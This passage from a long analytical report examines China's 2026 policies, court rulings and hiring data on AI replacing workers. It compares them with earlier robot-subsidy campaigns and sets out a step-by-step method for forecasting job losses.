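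The form also differs from the 2014 campaign in what it asks about jobs. Applicants must state their output per worker now and on completion, and describe how the project will help employment. Firms applying through the city's high-tech zone must also estimate how many new jobs they will create. No applicant has to report how many workers the machines will replace. Officials now have reason to collect flattering numbers of new jobs, as they did with replaced workers in 2014.

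### The guidance of October 2026

The State Council's General Office dated its guidance 16 October 2026 and published it a week later. The title, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见*, translates roughly as "Opinions on Adapting to AI and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Model of Development". Most of the guidance's 18 tasks concern training, job services, new occupations and support for AI businesses. Two deal directly with how employers bring in AI.

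The first tells officials to prioritise AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, it tells them to be cautious about the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI, to limit the shock to workers. It also encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which an employer deploying AI on a large scale warns the affected workers in advance and helps them move to other work. Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026) reported that the term had never appeared in a national policy document before.

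The second introduces job-risk assessment. When reviewing an AI project that could cause a large shock to employment, officials should assess the risk to jobs if the project is in a field that businesses need government permission to enter. A robotaxi company, which needs a permit, would probably be covered. In other fields, officials should carry out assessments "in light of actual conditions", which leaves the decision to them.

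Most office automation never reaches such a review. Beijing News (新京报), in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), describes a woman named Guo who checked AI-translated subtitles for a Guangdong company that sells short dramas abroad. The company later gave the checking to AI as well and abolished her job. It didn't need permission, so there was no approval process in which an official could have required an assessment. Guo bargained for one month to look for work while still employed.

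#### What is binding

The guidance requires provincial governments and ministries to carry it out but creates no duty for employers. Zhang Ying, a legal commentator, explains in *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026) that it is an administrative policy document, which ranks below laws and regulations, and that it contains no penalties. The State Council also did not define a "large" shock, set a method of assessment or list the labour-intensive industries. Beijing News adds that neither the length of the buffer period nor workers' pay during it has been set.

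Some provinces may fill these gaps. In September 2026 Jiangsu, the province north of Shanghai, listed a buffer period and a minimum share of human workers in labour-intensive industries as ideas to explore. Unlike a robot replacement target, a minimum share would limit automation, but Jiangsu has not published a number for it.

Zhang Ying, a lawyer, expects binding rules on job assessments within one to two years and advises companies to start keeping records now. The forecast is plausible because Chinese ministries and provinces often turn broad State Council documents into detailed rules.

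#### Who pays

The State Council provided no money for buffer periods, so any company that chooses to offer one pays for it. Workers who lose their jobs can claim unemployment insurance if they have contributed for at least a year and did not leave voluntarily. Under the guidance, local governments should also offer displaced workers training and job referrals, subject to existing rules.

Companies' main financial incentive to keep staff predates the guidance. Since 2015, the unemployment insurance fund has refunded part of the contributions paid by firms that lay off few or no workers. According to Guangming Daily's *失业保险打出稳就业“组合拳”* (2026), the refund is at most 60 percent of the previous year's contributions for small and medium-sized firms and 30 percent for large ones, and the current scheme runs until the end of 2026.

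The refund is small compared with a worker's wage. For a worker who earns 5,000 yuan a month, a combined worker and employer contribution of 1 percent comes to 600 yuan a year. A large firm gets back at most 180 yuan of that, while replacing the worker saves 60,000 yuan a year in wages. A firm with 1,000 such workers gets back at most 180,000 yuan, the yearly pay of three of them. Dongguan's offer of 10 million yuan for one automation project is more than 50 times as much.

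Some large employers are paying to retrain their own workers. In June 2026 the online retailer JD.com announced that it would send its 700,000 front-line workers to more than 120 vocational schools to learn robot repair and maintenance. Zhang Ying notes that such jobs are expected to absorb only about 10,000 of them. JD.com has had more success in customer service, where it says thousands of employees have moved into upgraded jobs. One agent with nearly ten years' experience now trains the AI that answers customers.

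### What the courts decided

The best-known ruling concerns a man the court identified only as Zhou. In November 2022 he became a quality supervisor at the technology subsidiary of a Hangzhou finance company, where he checked and corrected an AI model's answers. Two years later the company decided it no longer needed him to do this. It offered him an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him in January 2025 when he refused.

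The company relied on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. This article allows an employer to dismiss a worker if the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that it can no longer be carried out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer must pay severance and give either 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay.

In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that introducing AI did not count as such a change, because the company had chosen to do it. The court upheld an award of more than 260,000 yuan for unlawful dismissal. It published the case as a model case; model cases guide judges but do not bind them.

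Two other decisions follow the same reasoning. In Beijing, an arbitration panel sided with a map-data collector whose employer had replaced the whole department with AI. In Guangzhou, the courts sided with a graphic designer, Wei, according to China National Radio's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026). Wei's employer had paid about 41,000 yuan in severance and pay in place of notice, and the courts ordered it to pay about 35,000 more. The company had created a new kind of design job in the same reorganisation, so it evidently still needed designers. It said it had offered Wei the new job but could not prove it.

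The Guangzhou judge, Chen Shiyuan, left open the possibility that AI could justify a dismissal. She said this would depend on whether AI's takeover of the particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. A court would also ask whether the work had disappeared permanently and whether training or a transfer could have kept the person employed. By late 2026, an employer would probably struggle to persuade a judge that it could not have foreseen AI's effect on a job.

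The legal line is not entirely clear, because the official examples of changed circumstances include a company moving or transferring its assets, and those are often the company's own decisions too.

These are also only three cases. In *AI工作“搭子”来了，劳动保护规则如何更新？* (2026), a Beijing judge told Workers' Daily that disputes involving AI are growing but still make up a small share of labour cases.

### What an employer may still do

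An employer can offer the worker training and another job on reasonable terms, negotiate a departure with severance, or stop hiring. It can also still lay people off in large numbers, which news coverage tends to miss. All three rulings concerned the dismissal of individuals under Article 40, though The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes them as meaning that AI does not justify mass layoffs.

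Article 41 covers mass layoffs, meaning cuts of at least 20 people or at least 10 percent of the workforce. "Major technological innovation" is one of the permitted grounds, provided that the company still has too many staff after changing people's contracts. The company must explain its plan to the union or to all staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report the plan to the labour authorities.

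Shen Jianfeng, a law professor, argues in Workers' Daily's *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026) that replacement by AI belongs under this heading. If that is right, a company that replaces 200 people with AI may have a lawful ground for dismissing them that a company replacing one person lacks. Employers seldom use this ground, because the standard is vague and the procedure is slow and expensive.

The penalty for an unlawful dismissal is also modest compared with the wages saved. Zhou's award equals about ten months of his old salary. Since compensation for unlawful dismissal is twice the normal severance, ending his job lawfully would have cost the company about half as much. A company that is sure its software can do the job may accept the award as a cost of replacing the worker.

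Other companies cite poor performance or a reorganisation instead of AI when they dismiss workers. Zhang Ying points out that judges examine the reason an employer states, so these companies will mostly face questions about procedure. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, the job still exists, and it is hard to show that AI replaced any particular one of the other seven. An employer that openly blames AI is therefore more likely to lose in court than one that hides AI's role.

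Companies can shrink most easily without dismissing employees. The business commentary *AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (斯凯有话说, 2026) reports that Chinese technology and entertainment companies began cutting contractors and freezing graduate recruitment in March 2026. When someone leaves, some managers have the rest of the team cover the work with AI for three months before deciding whether to hire. Dongguan's helmet factory shrank in the same way. The rulings do not protect graduates who were never hired, and the state mainly helps them by paying employers up to 1,500 yuan for each young person hired.

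### A change of course, or a cushion

Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe the guidance as a shift from responding to layoffs towards preventing them. Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, also favours prevention. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), he argued that law and policy should steer developers away from building AI to replace workers, and that using less labour is not the only way to raise productivity. On this reading, the courts, the guidance and Jiangsu's proposed minimum share of human workers are all part of the shift towards prevention. Officials have also stopped boasting about how many workers their machines have replaced.

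The government has reasons to take AI's threat to jobs seriously. Youth unemployment is about 17 percent, and more than 200 million people work in the gig economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told the New York Times that Chinese officials pay close attention to public anger online, which grew after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian in Wuhan.

Sheehan also sees a conflict between an "all-out push" to spread AI and the wish for no jobs to suffer. Ruby Scanlon of the Center for a New American Security, another US think tank, describes the newer policies as a backstop for employees. Scanlon's description fits the documents better, because the State Council has not lowered the AI Plus targets and the guidance tells officials to pursue AI Plus more deeply. The guidance also advises starting with dangerous and understaffed work. Officials made the same case for robots ten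 years ago, when nearly every factory owner in Dongguan claimed to be short of workers, so this priority would have excluded few of them.

Local officials have targets for adoption rates, robot revenue and smart factories, but nobody has set a maximum for jobs lost to AI. The targets in 2014 were similarly one-sided.

The best evidence of a real change would be projects that officials stopped because of the harm to workers. The closest example is from Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang that had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects by November 2025. Its officials postponed one, a platform for managing electricity supply, partly because it would have supported too few local jobs. Beijing News does not report that they stopped any project because it would replace workers.

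## What the robot campaigns can and cannot predict about AI

Tiantai's one postponed project offers little evidence of what Chinese officials will do as AI takes over more work. The robot campaigns provide a longer record, but people with very different expectations about AI could each find support in it.

### Three positions

Some observers expect the Chinese state to speed up replacement. Chan and Fu (2026), in the Associated Press story *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, quote Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying the government is "really into diffusing AI across the economy", so AI may reach some fields sooner in China than elsewhere. Qian did not mention robots, but the robot campaigns fit this view. The number of cities with purchase subsidies rose from two to 93 in nine years, and in Ma's model a 20 percent subsidy raises demand for robots by 65 percent.

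Others expect the state to slow AI down once it threatens jobs. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, argues that the Communist Party's hold on power depends on rising living standards, and that even local officials respond to complaints because they fear protest. Scanlon does not discuss the robot campaigns, which fit this argument poorly. Dongguan kept paying for machines after the Foxconn alarm of 2016 and changed little except the wording it used.

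A sceptic could answer both by saying that factory robots are a poor guide to AI. This is an inference from how the technologies differ, since none of the economists quoted here makes that argument about the campaigns. Cai Fang, who comes closest, wrote in a recent book that "job destruction often precedes and outweighs job creation," according to DealStreetAsia's *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy*. By Scanlon's account, Cai argued in February 2026 that AI would soon match or exceed human intelligence and increasingly replace all human jobs. If Cai is right, the history of machines that each took over one routine task is of limited use for predicting how AI will affect jobs.

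These positions part on whether money holds employers back, whether the affected workers have political weight, and how fast adoption turns into lost jobs.

### Whether money is the obstacle

A factory must pay for a robot before the robot saves it any money, so a subsidy, a tax cut or a bank loan could matter. By contrast, companies rent AI software by the month or pay per token, the small unit of text that providers use to measure usage. Caixin's *稳就业｜当企业购买token来代替扩招员工* (2026) describes companies buying tokens instead of expanding their staff.

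A purchase subsidy has very little effect when software is cheap. Suppose an office worker costs 10,000 yuan a month and an AI service for that worker costs 1,000 (both numbers are invented). The service pays for itself if it saves more than 10 percent of the worker's time. A 20 percent subsidy lowers that threshold to 8 percent, so it changes the decision only for employers who expect to save between 8 and 10 percent.

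AI should also favour strong firms less than robots did, because a workshop that cannot borrow to buy a robot can still pay a monthly bill for AI. It might therefore help small newcomers, which robot subsidies seem to have hurt. Chan and Fu describe a scriptwriter, Wang Zhicheng, who resigned after the parent company laid off about half of its 13 writers and then started a picture-book studio. One case doesn't show that AI helps newcomers in general, but the number of new companies in fields that use AI heavily would be worth tracking.

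Money still matters for AI that needs physical equipment. Robotaxis, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots cost as much to finance as other machinery, so the evidence from the robot campaigns should apply to them fairly well. Even office software has costs beyond the subscription, because someone has to reorganise the work and check the results, and a refund on equipment covers little of that.

For office software, then, the state cannot speed adoption much by offering subsidies or slow it by withdrawing them. Qian's expectation could still hold if the government works through orders to state-owned companies, its own purchases and political pressure on managers. The robot campaigns barely tested those methods on ordinary private firms.

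### Whether the affected workers have political weight

Robots in Guangdong mostly replaced migrant workers, many of whom left quietly. Wu and Sun thought local workers were more likely to stay and protest.

AI affects a different group of workers than robots did. Giuntella and colleagues found that robots harmed older and less educated workers the most, and men more than women. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) identifies women and young people as the groups in China most at risk from generative AI. Many of these young people are graduates in big cities, and 12.7 million more were due to graduate in 2026, according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*.

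Scanlon's strongest example of officials yielding to workers is Wuhan, where taxi drivers petitioned the city in 2024 to restrict Baidu's robotaxis. The authorities froze approvals for new vehicles and for expansion into other cities for several months. Scanlon has only one industry representative's word that the delivery company Meituan also limited its driverless vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers. Many couriers are migrants, so local registration cannot fully explain who gets protected.

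Taxi drivers and couriers also each form a single occupation that works on public streets, and the machines that threaten them need permits, which officials can withhold. A graduate whom nobody hires has no employer to strike against and no permit to contest. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could replace coders. Chan and Fu mention no official objection to the layoffs.

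A Chinese vice premier was "shaken" in 2025 when the country's largest employers described what AI might do to their workforces, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Semafor. The government has since told companies not to eliminate roles because of AI. Courts have also sided with displaced workers, but Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) identifies enforcement as the weak point of laws that, on paper, protect workers more than Germany's do in some respects.

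Officials also have a demographic reason to continue. Xuenan Cao, a professor at San Francisco Bay University, told the Associated Press that automation could partly offset a shrinking workforce, since by 2050 China is projected to have fewer than two working-age adults for each retired person. Peng Zhang made much the same case for robots in Shunde. The argument is reasonable for 2050, but it doesn't help people who graduated in 2026.

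Officials will therefore probably respond unevenly, slowing AI where it displaces workers in visible, licensed occupations and mostly not intervening in office work. Short dramas, which are serials watched on phones, may be an early example. The state gave grants for AI-made content, audiences tired of the glut, and officials then offered support to human actors. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, interprets this as a partial adjustment of the kind China makes when an industry overproduces, and says the commitment to AI remains intact.

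### Whether adoption takes years or months

China's annual robot installations quadrupled between 2015 and 2022, while the share of industrial firms using AI models and agents rose almost fivefold between 2024 and 2025. Chan and Fu report that the number of live-action short dramas in the first quarter of 2026 was about 75 percent lower than a year earlier.

According to Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*, Citigroup called AI adoption in China "widespread but still shallow", though it estimated that AI could eventually displace 70 million workers, just under a tenth of the workforce. But in programming, the technology's limits are no longer a convincing reason to expect slow change. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Fei, who had doubted that AI could do the work well, now calls mid-level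 coders "essentially replaceable in most of the cases".

Jobs don't necessarily disappear as fast as firms adopt the technology. Employers in China avoid dismissing people if they can, so a company often shrinks only as fast as its staff leave. Factory workers in Guangdong left quickly, but office staff leave much less often. For example, if 15 of a company's 100 office workers leave each year and it had planned to grow by ten, it would normally hire 25 people. If it hired no one, it would shrink by 15 that year without dismissing anyone.

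| What the company does with AI | Hires in the year | Staff at year's end | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as planned | 25 | 110 | 0 |
| Cancels the growth | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| Also stops replacing leavers | 0 | 85 | 0 |

In the middle row, hiring falls by 40 percent while the payroll stays the same. Even if the company stopped hiring entirely, it would take more than four years to halve its staff, but a graduate looking for a first job would feel the change in the first month. Adoption could therefore take months and the fall in employment could take years. The collapse of entry-level hiring could take somewhere in between, depending on how many employers act at once.

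Caixin reports that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, interviewed people at 58 of its corporate customers and found that direct layoffs were rare, but two-thirds of the companies were cutting back on hiring. About three in ten of those were letting departments shrink by not filling vacancies, and most of the others had given up on hiring they would have needed to expand. These companies use AI heavily, buy it from the company that interviewed them, and are not specifically Chinese, but the pattern roughly matches what Dongguan's managers did with robots.

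Large technology companies have cut staff faster, by up to 30 percent in some departments since the spring of 2026. Staff turnover therefore limits the speed of replacement only as long as employers prefer to avoid conflict over layoffs.

### What hiring in China shows so far

A Bloomberg analysis of three Chinese recruitment sites, summarised in *En Chine, les offres d'emploi s'effondrent face à l'IA* (Bloj, 2026), found that the number of ads fell by 52 percent between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025. Ads for software developers fell by 71 percent. Ads for occupations exposed to AI, such as accountants, designers and customer service staff, fell by about 10 percentage points more than ads for other occupations.

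The 10-point gap between exposed jobs and other jobs is the part of the decline that bears on AI. If ads for exposed jobs fell by 57 percent and ads for jobs that AI hardly affects fell by 47 percent, which would fit the published figures, then the second fall was more than four-fifths as large as the first. The property market had begun to shrink five years earlier and had hurt hiring generally, as the Russian news agency Prime notes in its summary. The data end in mid-2025, before most firms had tried AI agents, so they may miss the larger effect.

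The total number of job ads is unreliable. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 752.6 million ads from five Chinese platforms. Its yearly count rose from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because its coverage widened, so the paper compares only each occupation's share of the ads. Any count of ads on recruitment sites has the same problem, and a gap between two groups of jobs is more trustworthy than a total.

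Chen and colleagues scored every task in the ads from 0 to 1 for how much of it a language model could take over, then gave each occupation the average score of its tasks. Java developers scored about 0.64 and delivery riders about 0.15. Between late 2023 and early 2026, occupations with higher scores lost share of ads, with a slope of −1.33 in log share. At that slope, the developers' share would fall by nearly half relative to the riders'.

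The correlation is only −0.25, so exposure accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between occupations. Many exposed occupations held up and many others shrank. Chen and colleagues say the pattern fits either a business-cycle or a technological explanation. The drift away from exposed work remained when they left out real estate, construction, and information and software, which is some evidence that the slump was not the whole cause.

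They also found that employers advertised fewer accounting jobs, but the remaining ads listed much the same mix of tasks as before, including tasks that AI could do. A robot on a packing line takes over a particular task, whereas these companies seem to want fewer people to do the same range of work, either because AI helps each person do more or because there is less work.

More recent figures show larger swings. Global Neighbours reports that in the first quarter of 2026, demand on the recruitment site Zhaopin was down from a year earlier by 29 percent for editors, 23 percent for customer service staff and 21 percent for visual designers. It was up 73 percent for jobs that need skills with large language models. Many of the workers Global Neighbours interviewed thought falling revenue and the slow economy were still the main pressures.

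The same article describes Xia Xue, who moved into AI video editing when her company switched to AI-made dramas. The company laid her off anyway, because the work had become easy enough for lower-paid, less experienced people. The Dongguan helmet maker had likewise replaced skilled cutters with novices once robots made that possible. Pay may be falling too. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that translation rates had dropped by more than half over several years.

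Unemployment among young people is high, but AI's part in it is hard to isolate. Bloomberg Law's *Unemployment Engulfs Key Chinese Age Group as AI Use Spreads* (2026) reports that the jobless rate for people aged 25 to 29 reached 7.7 percent in March 2026, up from 7.2 percent a year earlier, and also lists seasonal pressures and the war in Iran as causes. In the US, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that prospects for exposed workers were already worsening before ChatGPT's release. If the same was true in China, part of the 10-point gap would have opened without AI.

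Economists disagree more about the future than about these numbers. Eswar Prasad of Cornell University expects AI to raise productivity but warned in the Associated Press story of a "severe disruptive effect on employment" and harm to social stability. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in a story that ran in Gulf Times that automation is pushing wages down and will keep raising youth unemployment. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, that AI has probably reduced hiring in some office jobs, but by less than the wider economic slump has.

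### Which way the reports err

Dongguan's officials had reason to overstate how many workers their machines replaced, and the city's total of 200,000 was probably too high. If funded firms employed half the workforce of the large firms and cut staff at the rate in the Guangdong survey, the total was about 1.3 to 1.7 times the actual number.

Incentives have reversed since the robot campaigns. Employers now have a legal reason not to blame AI when they cut staff, and a city that must avoid large-scale unemployment has no reason to correct a manager who calls the cuts a reorganisation.

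Beijing's handling of youth unemployment data shows how politically sensitive the numbers are. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* recounts that the government stopped publishing the rate after it reached 21.3 percent in mid-2023, then resumed with a new measure that excludes students. There is a case for excluding them, but because the measure changed, the published rates don't show whether the new series' peak of 18.9 percent in August 2025 was better or worse than 2023.

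Officials can also make youth unemployment look better by choosing which months to compare. The rate usually bottoms out in June, just before graduates start looking for work. It was 14.9 percent in June 2026, its lowest in a year, and analysts expected it to climb back towards 20 percent within two months, according to TechNews' *法人：畢業潮加 AI 衝擊，中國青年失業率恐重返 20%* (2026). An official who compared that June with the previous August could announce a four-point improvement that was mostly seasonal.

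Officials still have good reason to exaggerate both AI *use*, for which the AI Plus programme sets targets, and the number of new AI jobs. AI-related roles made up 26.2 percent of openings advertised by "new economy" companies in early 2026, up from 2.3 percent a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026). An elevenfold rise in one year must include many old jobs with new titles, much as relabelling once helped Dongguan count 400 robot companies.

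A forecaster should therefore discount reported adoption and job creation, and treat reported job losses from AI as a minimum. Nobody has measured how much those losses are understated, and inverting the robot-era factor to correct them would be guesswork. Data that nobody uses to grade officials, such as social insurance contributions by company, contractors' payrolls and shares of job ads, would be a better guide.

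### A forecasting procedure

The record of the robot campaigns suggests estimating an announcement's effects in eight steps, checking at each step how much of what was announced remains. For example, a city with 3 million workers might announce that it will subsidise 1,000 factory automation projects over three years, at rates of up to 20 percent.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
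| 1. Announced target (projects) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Invented |
| 2. Funded projects | 900 | 1,200 | 1,800 | Dongguan's results against its targets; middle assumed |
| 3. Installed machines | 25,000 | 34,000 | 50,000 | Dongguan's average of 28 per project |
| 4. Additional projects | 108 | 240 | 720 | 12 to 40 percent, from Ma's model; middle of 20 percent assumed |
| 5. Jobs cut on their lines | 7,200 | 18,000 | 61,000 | Cuts of 67 to 85 percent, from Huang; middle of 75 percent and lines of 100 people assumed |
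| 6. Jobs cut in those firms | 1,800 | 9,000 | 46,000 | 25, 50 and 75 percent of step 5, all assumed |
| 7. Net loss in the city | 0 | 4,500 | 46,000 | None, half or all of step 6, all assumed |
| 8. Policy response | New slogan | New slogan | Some projects delayed | Judgement from Dongguan and Tiantai |

In the middle case, the city would truthfully report that its 1,200 projects had freed 90,000 workers. The subsidy itself would have eliminated about 4,500 jobs, a twentieth of that number and 0.15 percent of the city's workforce. Most of the difference comes from step 4, because factories would have bought most of the machines anyway.

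Skipping step 4 lets the reader estimate how many jobs the city will lose to automation, whatever the cause. The middle estimate is then 22,500, or 0.75 percent of the workforce, which is five times the figure with step 4 included. Newspapers tend to confuse the two figures.

The high case is unlikely because it multiplies every unfavourable guess together. Losses could still exceed it, since rivals without robots could lose orders and lay off workers whom no step includes. The low case could turn into a gain, since several of the city studies found more employment where robots spread. For a forecaster who believes the subsidies persuaded nobody, step 4 is zero, and so is everything below it. The effect may also be temporary if the subsidies only brought purchases forward.

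Step 6 is the weakest. Surveys show that most firms that automated dismissed nobody, but no survey tracked the replaced workers closely enough to show how many positions firms eliminated. One good survey of this would narrow the forecast more than another study of robot exposure.

For step 8, none of Tiantai's 13 assessments stopped a project for replacing workers, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about one in five. Dongguan's record suggests that the language is very likely to change and that payments are unlikely to end. A forecaster might put the probability that payments end at 10 percent, which is also an assumption.

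### Where the procedure breaks for AI

If the same city instead announced that 70 percent of its companies would use AI agents by the end of 2027, the first step would fail because the national target does not define use. Steps 2 and 3 would mostly disappear because companies can subscribe without a grant or an inspection, so the city would have no invoices to count.

For AI, the usual evidence for step 4, a comparison of cities with and without subsidies, is much weaker. AI services reach every city at about the same time and need little money, so the differences between cities would be small even if the national effect were large. The comparison would also miss the cycle in step 7. If AI lowers pay and hiring everywhere, people spend less, and firms with weak sales look for further savings. Farquharson reports that many Chinese economists fear this cycle.

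Steps 5 and 6 depend on having a production line where workers can be counted and a payroll that shrinks. With AI, jobs may instead be lost when a company never advertises a post or doesn't renew a contract with an agency in another province. The range of 67 to 85 percent also came from machines whose abilities stayed fixed for years after installation. Software improves while the city is still writing its plan, so a forecast based on AI's abilities on the day of the announcement will be out of date before the target year.

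The parts of the robot record that depend on people's incentives should apply better to AI. They include counts that make the programmes look good, hiring freezes in place of layoffs, public money that goes to employers rather than the workers they replace, and slogans that change before the programmes do.

Several observations over the next year or two would show which expectation is right:

- Hiring for exposed jobs falls as fast in cities without AI programmes as in cities with them. That would mean local programmes add little, and it would count against using the campaigns as evidence that the state can speed up AI.
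- Officials refuse permits, lower the AI Plus targets, or put a number on a minimum share of human workers, as Jiangsu has considered. Scanlon's view would then have much better support than a freeze of several months in Wuhan.
- Companies cut office payrolls faster than staff normally leave, within months of adopting a stronger model. Robot-era timescales would be useless for such firms.
- Ads for accountants, designers and programmers recover when the property market and consumer spending do. Most of the fall since 2022 would then have been an ordinary slump.
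- Small firms use AI agents as intensively as large ones. This would confirm that money is no longer the main obstacle, and that subsidising AI software mostly pays companies for what they already do.
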